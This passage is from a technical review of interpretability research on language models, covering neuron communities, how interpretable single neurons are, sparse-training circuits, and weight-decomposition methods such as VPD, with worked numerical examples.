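The same trial is a reason for caution about the density papers. When Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons by activation strength, ignoring the gradient, coverage fell to 2.7%, slightly below that of the shuffled communities. Accounting for the size of each neuron's output vector made no real difference. Both density papers rank edges by size alone. Finding recurring groups is a different task from reproducing a prediction, and the May traces beat a random baseline at every size. Still, a ranking that accounted for effects might well find smaller traces.

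### Six neurons that vote

The six neurons for words after "an" are in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. Removing them gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, compared with 0.053 when nearly all the other neurons in those layers were removed instead. On these prompts, the model gives its most likely next word an average probability of 0.57. Removing the six neurons changes this probability by 0.42 on average, while removing the others changes it by 0.08. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential", but without the six neurons it predicts "crucial", as if the article had been "a".

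Removing every MLP neuron in the six layers, except the few that are always active, gives a median divergence of 3.15, which is less damage than removing the six neurons alone. The other neurons must therefore push the prediction towards the wrong words on many prompts, and the six normally outweigh them.

The community also rarely matters when the behaviour is absent, which most circuits are never tested for. It passed the three tests on 20,339 prompts in the held-out text, and 99.7% of them ended in the article "an". But the model can sometimes reach the right word without it. In stock phrases such as "to give you an example", removing the community changes almost nothing.

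Shilov and colleagues then tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the community had passed, with the other neurons in those layers switched off:

| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Layers 5 and 14 only | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 only | about 0.2 |
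| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the effect on its own, but the other five neurons can replace it almost perfectly. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting.

The neurons may simply add to the same logits, rather than compensate for each other as GPT-2's backup heads do. Suppose the logits of vowel words start 3 below those of other words and each neuron raises them by 2. With all six neurons, vowel words lead by 9 and have a probability of 99.99%. With five they lead by 7 and have 99.9%, with three they have 95%, and with one they have 27%. Each neuron contributes equally, but removing the first barely changes the probability because the probability was already close to 1. KL divergence depends on probabilities, so it can't distinguish simple addition from real backup. Measuring the change in logits would help to tell them apart.

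Other communities are less robust, and a small one can depend on a single neuron. One community of seven neurons copies names from earlier in the text, such as the "Delta" in a file called "Delta.exe". Removing one of its neurons, in layer 23, raised the community's mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### The other 90% of prompts

The communities mostly handle phrases, formatting and grammar. A language model sorted those from one resolution setting into types, and its labels are only a rough guide:

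| Type | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases ("each other") | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Holding back an overused word | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |

Grammar has few communities, but each covers many prompts. Retrieval and computation include arithmetic and factual recall, which are closer to the behaviours people worry about. At this setting, all the communities together explained 5.7% of prompts, so those for retrieval and computation explained fewer than one in 500.

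Shilov and colleagues suggest that training may dedicate a few neurons to a frequent and exact task, such as closing a bracket, to protect it from interference. They did not test this, and their search also finds frequent tasks most easily.

A prompt without a community may still have a small mechanism. At each resolution, the clustering puts every neuron in only one community, which separates groups that share a neuron. More prompts of the same kind are unlikely to help much, since the trial run with a tenth as many had already reached nearly 10%. Extending the search to earlier tokens might help more. For "2+5=", some neurons may read the numbers where they occur and others may add them at the equals sign, but searching only the last token can find only the second group.

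## Surveys of what single neurons do

A prediction that needs thousands of neurons would still be understandable if someone could say what each neuron does. Two studies in 2023 made this look unlikely. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic rated how interpretable the neurons of a small one-layer model were, on a scale from 0 to 14. The median score was 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what the neuron did. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the process of interpreting neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by their most generous measure.

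Cammarata started the OpenAI project and now works at the company Goodfire. He recalls both figures in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay arguing that the field gave up on neurons too soon. He calls the argument a working hypothesis. Goodfire has a stake in it because it sells interpretability. longterm-wiki lists its core product as Ember, a service that lets customers' software use interpretability tools. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

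### Re-reading the old examples

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron comes from the image classifier InceptionV1 and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual explanation, that the neuron "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it". Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape shared by cats and cars, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's interview with him.

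Another example from the same network introduced the idea of superposition to the field. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to be spread over a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the feature there and that later neurons recovered it from the combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron does this, and he knows of no other published circuit with this structure. If he is right, the example is not evidence for superposition, because a network that stores a feature across shared neurons must also have a way to recover it, as the ReLU did for the three features in the triangle network.

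Almost no neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1 made sense to the early researchers. Cammarata blames the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and the weak tools of the time. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had coarser concepts, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. This counts against the idea that networks pack unrelated features together when they run short of neurons, since the small versions should then have been the messiest.

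This is the best evidence in the essay, because it comes from changing the supposed cause and observing the result. But it depends on Cammarata's own judgement of what is easy to interpret, and it concerns image models. It also does not show whether features overlap in a language model's residual stream. Linsefors expects to find superposition there, although she doubts that it occurs among neurons.

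*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, however, compares neurons in the image classifier AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and finds that the principal components give more complete and easier-to-understand explanations. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so this result does not contradict Cammarata's claim that newer architectures have cleaner neurons.

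### How a neuron collects its triggers

Language models also have neurons that respond to several things, and Cammarata explains most of them by what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts with one trigger and gains related triggers, which lead to others in turn. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The first and last triggers would look unrelated to anyone who saw only the finished neuron. He first described the idea in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons* (2021), before he had watched neurons develop.

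The two explanations make different predictions about which things share a neuron. Under superposition the choice is nearly arbitrary, so a copy of the model trained from a different random start should pair "iy" with something else. Under recursive generalisation the partner might also differ between copies, but a short chain of related steps should always connect it to "iy". However, a patient researcher can find a chain between almost any two things after the fact, and the V shape shared by cats and cars may be such a chain. A fair test would be to predict the next offshoot from an early checkpoint of the model, then train it further and see whether the offshoot appears.

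The activation of a gated neuron can be positive or negative, so Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole" with its own job. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

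These percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata says in a footnote. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines of the period, so whether it has one job or several related ones depends on whether weak activations count. The same neuron also seemed to have unrelated jobs, but in many of those cases it was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which his tool missed because it used only earlier text. He says he included an overall number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

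The 1.7% and 90% figures for interpretable neurons therefore can't be read as a rise, because the models are different, the tools are better, and the standard has changed. *NeuronScope* (January 2026) describes much the same situation in the older vocabulary, treating neurons in three open models as polysemantic, meaning that several distinct patterns of text activate them. It used a system of cooperating language models to separate these patterns and revise the explanations against each neuron's real activations. The revised explanations matched those activations better than explanations written in a single pass. Both sides agree that many neurons have more than one trigger, but disagree about whether the triggers are related.

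### Keeping only the strongest neurons

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tried to replace such judgements with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Together, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in each layer. When the researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

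To see how much damage that is, suppose the loss was 2 nats. A rise of 2.9% is 0.058 nats, which multiplies the model's typical probability for the correct token by

$$e^{-0.058} \approx 0.94$$

So a token that had a probability of 13.5% would now have 12.8%. This hardly matters if the drop is spread evenly across tokens. But average loss would rise by the same amount if 99 tokens in 100 were unaffected and the probability of the remaining one fell by a factor of about 330, so a rare behaviour may not survive even when average loss rises only slightly.

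The experiment also picks a new set of 320 neurons for every token, so it measures how many neurons the model needs at once but can't show whether a behaviour uses the same neurons each time it occurs.

### Sorting a neuron's firings into modes

Tigges and colleagues asked how many roles a neuron has. Whether two pieces of text count as one concept is partly subjective, so they looked at the neuron's connections instead. For each of many firings, they traced which earlier neurons had driven the activation and which later neurons used the output. They then clustered these small subcircuits into groups called modes. Two firings on very different text belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same inputs and effects in both.

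Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for the overwhelming share of their causal effect, and the rest had only a few. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Defining a neuron's job by these modes is better than defining it by similarity of text, because the modes describe what the model does with the neuron. This still requires some judgement, since the number of clusters depends partly on how different two items must be before the method separates them. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

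### Predicting a neuron from a sentence

A description of a neuron is useful only if it lets someone predict what the neuron will do. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. They then gave the descriptions to another model and tested that model in three ways.

The first test, detection, was to predict whether a neuron would fire on a given passage. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random passages, but random text is an easy comparison. Someone who knows only that a neuron has to do with American geography could tell its passages from random ones, without knowing that it responds to Colorado but not Utah.

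An accuracy of 95% is also less useful than it seems when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires on 1% of passages, and the model is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it does not. Out of 10,000 passages, the model correctly predicts firing on 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires, but it also wrongly predicts firing on 495 of the other 9,900. Only about one in six of its predictions of firing is correct.

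In the second test, simulation, the model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token, in the range where the neuron fires strongly. Ablating the neuron raises the loss, and replacing its activations with the simulated ones reverses some of that increase. The simulations reversed 73% of the recoverable increase, which may be less than the total increase. For example, if an ablation raised the loss by 10 units and 8 of them were recoverable, a score of 73% would mean recovering 5.8 units, or 58% of the total.

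Simulation is a harder test than detection because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron activates, and the score depends on how those predicted activations affect the model. But it tests only one neuron at a time. Small errors in thousands of simulated neurons might cancel out or build up, and finding out which would require replacing many neurons together.

Finally, the model wrote new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that merely fitted the examples in the corpus would probably not have led to stronger activations. The result therefore shows that the descriptions capture something that drives the neurons, though not that they capture everything that does.

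All three tests favour strong firings, and Tigges and colleagues argue that these are the firings that matter. They found that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd, one range for each pole. The percentiles depend on which text the researchers use. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks what the test documents contained, and whether the results would hold for jailbreaks, gibberish or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron that rarely fires strongly on ordinary web pages could do so often on any of these.

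### Larger models need more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. In late November a pseudonymous group, inneratom-ai, extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and asked how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose in every family:

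| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The figures are consistent. If 14,000 neurons are 37.9% of the smallest Gemma 3, it has about 37,000 neurons, and if 286,000 are 21.5% of the largest, it has about 1.33 million. The largest therefore has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, which matches the growth inneratom-ai reports. This rules out an arithmetic slip, but checking for measurement errors would require repeating the experiment.

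inneratom-ai also found that the headline figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B leaves out part of the model. Besides the experts that the router picks, each token passes through a shared expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting it raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. That is what one would expect if the shared expert has about 510 neurons per layer, since

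$$\frac{320 + 510}{4096 + 510} \approx 0.18$$

Ranking the shared neurons along with the others lowers the necessary proportion to 12%. The model is still sparse, but less so than the original figure suggests.

A subtler problem is that the router may make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sent mostly recipes to one expert, every neuron in that expert would seem to specialise in cooking. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with one from k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the input token.

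The title of the reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, is stronger than its data justify. Cammarata claims that a person can understand nearly every neuron, and a count of neurons neither supports nor refutes that. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of his 90% figure. The count does matter for anyone who wants to explain a whole prediction, because they would have to account for 286,000 neurons even if each had a clear description.

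Fewer neurons may actually be needed, because both studies chose neurons by how strongly they activated, which was a poor guide to importance in the search for neuron communities. Preserving the probability of every token is also a much stricter test than preserving one choice. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for the choice between a singular and a plural verb.

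### What a neuron adds to the stream

Shone and Dunlap, researchers at Anthropic, studied what a neuron contributes when it fires, whereas most surveys focus on what makes it fire. Each neuron's output vector is fixed, so its output could have a single meaning even if the inputs that trigger it look unrelated.

They read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a model's internal activity into words. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here describes how a small change at one layer would alter what comes later. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one linear map per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, warn that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the average, and describe an improved version that mostly discards them. Some readings of individual neurons may therefore be wrong.

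One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B shows why it is worth examining a neuron's output as well as when it fires. The neuron is active in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when it fires does not mention the name John, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream. Its gate opens only when its other factor is negative, so it always adds the reverse of its output vector, and that reversed vector represents "John".

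Shone and Dunlap report three findings, each of which answers an old objection to studying neurons:

- A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
- A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers, although earlier work had suggested that each layer represents concepts in its own way.
- They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to that fact.

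The first finding does not mean that 99% of neurons have a single trigger. The "John" neuron clearly has at least two, so a monitor that used it to detect talk of password cracking would also flag discussion of the Bible. The neuron's role in the model is clear in both cases, but its activity alone is not enough to distinguish them.

The third finding matters most for the choice between circuits and distributed computation, because it partly supports both. Recall of a fact is distributed in the sense that no small group of neurons is necessary for it. Yet the individual parts can be interpreted, like the capital-city and French neurons that together favour "Paris". Distributed computation can therefore be readable, though people have often assumed otherwise.

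### From a legible neuron to a legible behaviour

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* relays MIT Technology Review's reporting of objections to the original essay from three well-known researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and thought the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook much.

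A year earlier, Potts had praised the field's rapid technical progress in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), a paper for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised. The first half of his objection has weakened somewhat since October, because Tigges and colleagues, and then Shone and Dunlap, supplied measurements where the essay had mostly offered observations. The second half still stands. Hilton's figure is hard to assess without knowing what it is a percentage of. If he means the share of a model's behaviour that anyone can explain from start to finish, it could be true even if 90% of neuron poles have one main function.

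Individual neurons could be easy to understand even when the circuit they form is complex, as in Llama's agreement circuit. If Cammarata's estimate for Qwen applied to this circuit's 200 neurons, a reader would fail to understand only 4 to 8 of them. But Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to recover most of the behaviour. Clear labels on the neurons make such a circuit easier to read, but they don't reduce the number of connections. Similarly, a person could have a label for each of the 28 addition neurons and still not know how the model adds until they saw how the clusters combine. Cammarata says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

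Researchers can connect neurons with behaviour more directly by steering the model with them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", meaning that it pushes the model in a fixed direction when the context activates it. For the *Neuron Persona Library*, researchers applied this push by hand for each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B, once in each direction, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up.

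This neuron may not normally control the model's identity. The researchers added a vector up to 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream at that layer, so the push could be larger than everything the model had computed up to that point. If the reply was incoherent, they tried weaker pushes, but never less than half the length of the stream. They also used only one question, and a language model labelled the replies without a human check. Without a comparison to random vectors of the same length, the library shows that forcing one neuron's direction can be enough to change a behaviour, but not that the behaviour normally depends on that neuron.

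Researchers can test whether neuron descriptions explain behaviour without intervening on the model. testingthewaters proposes that an explanation should predict what the model will do better than reading the prompt does. This standard is hard to meet for ordinary text, because a person who reads "The capital of France is" already knows what comes next. The informative prompts are those where the model's response is hard to predict from the text, such as a jailbreak that may or may not work. A researcher could give one group of people the prompt and another group the prompt plus descriptions of the most active neurons, then compare how well each group predicts whether the model will comply.

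## Networks trained or taken apart to expose sparse parts

Ordinary training does little to keep a network's circuits small. Some researchers have therefore changed the training so that the network uses only a few connections. This produces smaller circuits, but it also changes the network, so the results may not apply to ordinary models. Others split the weights of an existing network into parts without changing the network, then check how few of those parts it needs at a time.

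### Training with almost every weight at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many of them.

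The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. To find a circuit for a task, they gave every node an on/off switch and trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. Each node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single coordinate that a layer reads or writes. The researchers froze the nodes outside the circuit at their average over general code, which also removes information that all of a task's prompts share. Most circuits had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

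Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges (nonzero weights between nodes) as circuits with the same task loss in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Ablating only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### Two circuits small enough to read

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

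1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP layer fire. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there. A positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value a single one.

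The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 may serve other behaviours. Only some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If each open bracket counts as 1, two in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list with only one bracket. The researchers predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the full model made it. Unmatched brackets in a comment before the list caused the opposite mistake.

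The researchers chose the tasks they traced by hand because they seemed simple, and even the bracket circuit was more complicated than this description. They left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which connect to the rest of the network through another 1,217 edges.

### What the sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. The researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match dense ones in efficiency.

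Making a model of fixed size sparser also makes it less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and has smaller circuits, but the researchers could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, says this is still a challenge.

Individual weights are easier to interpret in sparse models than in dense ones, though most remain unexplained. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes an automated search for a simple rule that explains each weight. The search found rules for up to 20–30% of the nonzero weights that mattered most to the loss in sparse models, compared with 0–3% in dense models.

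### Fewer edges do not mean fewer parts

The 16-fold figure is a ratio of edge counts, and a sparse model has fewer edges everywhere. If ten neurons each read from ten coordinates, a dense model has 100 edges between them. A sparse model might have 15, even if its circuit includes the same 20 nodes. A smaller edge count helps someone who wants to trace every connection, but it doesn't show that fewer nodes are involved in the behaviour.

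In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) counted circuits' weights and nodes separately in vision transformers, which classify images. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of a trained model's weights, retrained it to recover accuracy, and identified the nodes needed to decide whether an image belonged to a given class. The pruned models' circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, respectively, than the dense model's, but slightly more nodes. The dense model's circuits contained 15% of all nodes on average, and the pruned models' circuits contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. Circuits for different classes shared as many nodes as they did before pruning.

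This result depended on limiting how much the model's normalisation step amplifies whatever remains after nodes are ablated. Without that limit, the pruned circuits looked smaller than the dense ones. The same amplification accounts for some of the apparent self-repair in language models.

Zhang's result shows that a network can lose most of its weights without its decisions becoming any simpler. It does not show that OpenAI's circuits have as many nodes as those in dense models, and a 12-node circuit is small by any standard. Zhang's models also differ greatly from OpenAI's. They process images, were dense for most of their training, and kept at least 100 times as large a share of their weights.

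### Removing attention edges after training

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, started from ordinary trained models and made only the attention sparse. In their version, each attention head has a gate for every pair of tokens. The gate $A_{ij}$ is 1 with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$ and otherwise 0, where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the head's query and key vectors for the two tokens and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The head's output at token $i$ is

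$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, w_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the usual attention weight and $v_j$ is the vector that the head takes from token $j$. A closed gate removes the edge completely. Further training then minimises the expected number of open gates, on condition that the prediction loss stays below a chosen limit. Whenever the loss is under the limit, the pressure to close gates increases.

| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Attention edges still active |
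|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

The loss therefore rose slightly. OLMo's loss rose by 0.047 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 5%. Its results on standard benchmarks remained close to those of the original model.

A GPT-2 head reading 64 tokens has 2,080 possible edges, because each token can attend to itself and to every earlier token. If the percentage refers to these edges, an average head uses four or five of them for the whole passage, so most heads must add nothing at most tokens. An ordinary head cannot close all of a token's edges, because its attention weights have to add up to 1. It has to attend to something even when it has no useful information to move, so some of the edges that Draye and colleagues removed may have done little in the first place.

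The circuits also shrank. On a task that involves copying a sequence of letters, accounting for 90% of GPT-2's behaviour took 61 heads before the extra training and 9 afterwards. On other tasks in the two models, such as the name task and the "greater than" task, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. The reduction in heads is more informative than the reduction in edges, because the sparse models have at least 200 times fewer active edges overall. Even a circuit with 97 times fewer edges therefore makes up a larger share of the model's active edges than it did before.

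### Did the dense model already work this way?

Draye and colleagues take their results to suggest that much of the computation in ordinary attention is redundant. In the original models, the removed edges might have been unnecessary all along, or they might have carried out necessary computation that further training moved elsewhere. The loss is the same in both cases, but running the original model with only the edges that the sparse version keeps would help to distinguish them.

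The drop from 61 heads to 9 favours the second possibility, since removing idle edges should have left the copying circuit largely unchanged. But Draye and colleagues ranked heads by patching them one at a time, which works badly when heads can compensate for one another, so the original circuit may have looked larger than it was.

In a clearer demonstration, they trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers, one with a penalty on attention edges, and both got the sums right. The penalised model attends to the digits it has to add, and then to the carry only if there is one. The other spreads information about every digit across all the tokens. Two networks can therefore do the same task equally well, one with a sparse mechanism and the other with a diffuse one. If a sparse model has the same loss as a dense one, that shows that a sparse solution exists, but not that the dense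 model uses it.

Showing that dense models resemble sparse ones requires evidence from dense models. The best example comes from the OpenAI researchers, who predicted from a sparse circuit that the model would make a mistake on long nested lists, then found that dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This would be expected if dense models also average over brackets, although they might get long lists wrong for other reasons.

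The OpenAI researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, linking the two at every layer with "bridges" that translate one model's activations into the other's. The training required the outputs to stay the same when a run started in one model and finished in the other. The researchers then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect.

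So the dense model has a direction that corresponds to the sparse model's signal, and pushing along it changes the output. This doesn't show that the dense model computes the signal in the same way. Like a transcoder, a bridged sparse model is a substitute trained to match the original's activations, and it may reach them by different steps.

### Splitting an ordinary model's weights

Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by leaving the model's weights unchanged and rewriting each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

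$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each part measures how far the input points along $v_c$ and writes that amount of $u_c$. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows superposition.

The difficulty is that there are endless ways to split a matrix. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

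Suppose every input lies along one of the axes, such as (3, 0) or (0, 2). With the first split, one part produces the whole output for (3, 0) and the other outputs zero. With the second, the parts output (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5), and every input requires both. The first split is the better description because it uses only one part at a time.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) turns this preference into a training method called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition). Linsefors, who cited VPD as evidence against superposition in neurons, is a co-author, and most of the others work at Goodfire. A second network uses the model's activations to give each part an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each token. Training favours low importances, but also requires the model's output to be preserved when the less important parts are scaled down. Each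 part can be multiplied by any number between its $g$ and 1, so a part with importance 0 can be fully on, fully off or anything in between.

Some of these multipliers are random, and an adversary chooses others to do as much damage as possible. This test is stricter than removing all the unimportant parts at once, as most circuit tests do. For instance, if two parts cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing but removing either one changes the output, so the stricter test counts both as important. It also stops the method from creating a separate part for every training example, because the unused parts would interfere when switched on.

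### Two hundred parts per token

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 parts, but only 9,972 had appreciable importance. On average, the model needed 205 of these at each token, or about 2%. When they repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many parts available, the number in use hardly changed. In transcoders, the number of features in use grew with the space available, a problem called feature splitting.

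The 205 parts do not fully reproduce the model:

| Parts switched on | Loss | Share of the original training needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the important parts kept, the model is about as good as it was after 12% of its training. Its loss is 8.5% higher, compared with the 2.9% rise that Tigges and colleagues allowed when they removed neurons.

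The adversarial test gave mixed results. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination of supposedly unimportant parts, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320, compared with 67 when every weight matrix was set to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues want the method to be more robust but do not think it should withstand every attack, because an adversarial search can combine tiny amounts of interference from many idle parts, and this interference would otherwise hardly matter. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

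### Six parts or 150

That choice greatly affects the size of a circuit. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for the smallest set of parts that still predicted "her" with all the others off. They found six, in two sensible pathways. One carries the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other signals that a pronoun may follow a verb like "lost". The six parts alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895, and they also worked for "The lady lost".

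The six-part circuit is excellent by the usual standards, but the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005 when an adversary could partly switch off parts outside it. The researchers then searched for a circuit that could withstand this interference and needed 150 parts. The larger circuit still gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under attack. The original six parts are enough to promote "her", but they do not suppress the pathways that favour other words. When the same sentence was about a prince, 95 of the 150 parts appeared again at the same positions.

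Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects much of the literature on circuits, because few researchers test for it. The six-part circuit is probably too small to be the full mechanism. The 150-part circuit may include more than the model normally uses, because the adversary creates combinations that the model never produces by itself, and some parts may be needed only to counter the resulting interference.

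VPD also changes what counts as distributed. Several attention heads, which make up most of the model's second layer, attend to recent tokens. In VPD's decomposition, this behaviour depends mainly on one query part and one key part, each of which extends across several heads. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that normally attend to them. However, both parts are active on more than 96% of tokens, so their activity does not identify any particular behaviour.

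### Larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried VPD on single matrices from larger models and got poor results. They asked a language model to find the odd one out among five passages, four on which a part was active and one on which it was not. With VPD's parts, the language model was right 20% of the time for Gemma 2 2B and 22% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 20% for guessing.

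Their own method, ASPD, scored 62% and 57%. It trains a sparse autoencoder together with the decomposition and assigns each part to one of the autoencoder's features, so the part is on exactly when the feature is. It also trains the parts to reproduce the output of their own matrix, whereas VPD uses the output of the whole model, which can be many layers away. Adding this local training to VPD helped only a little.

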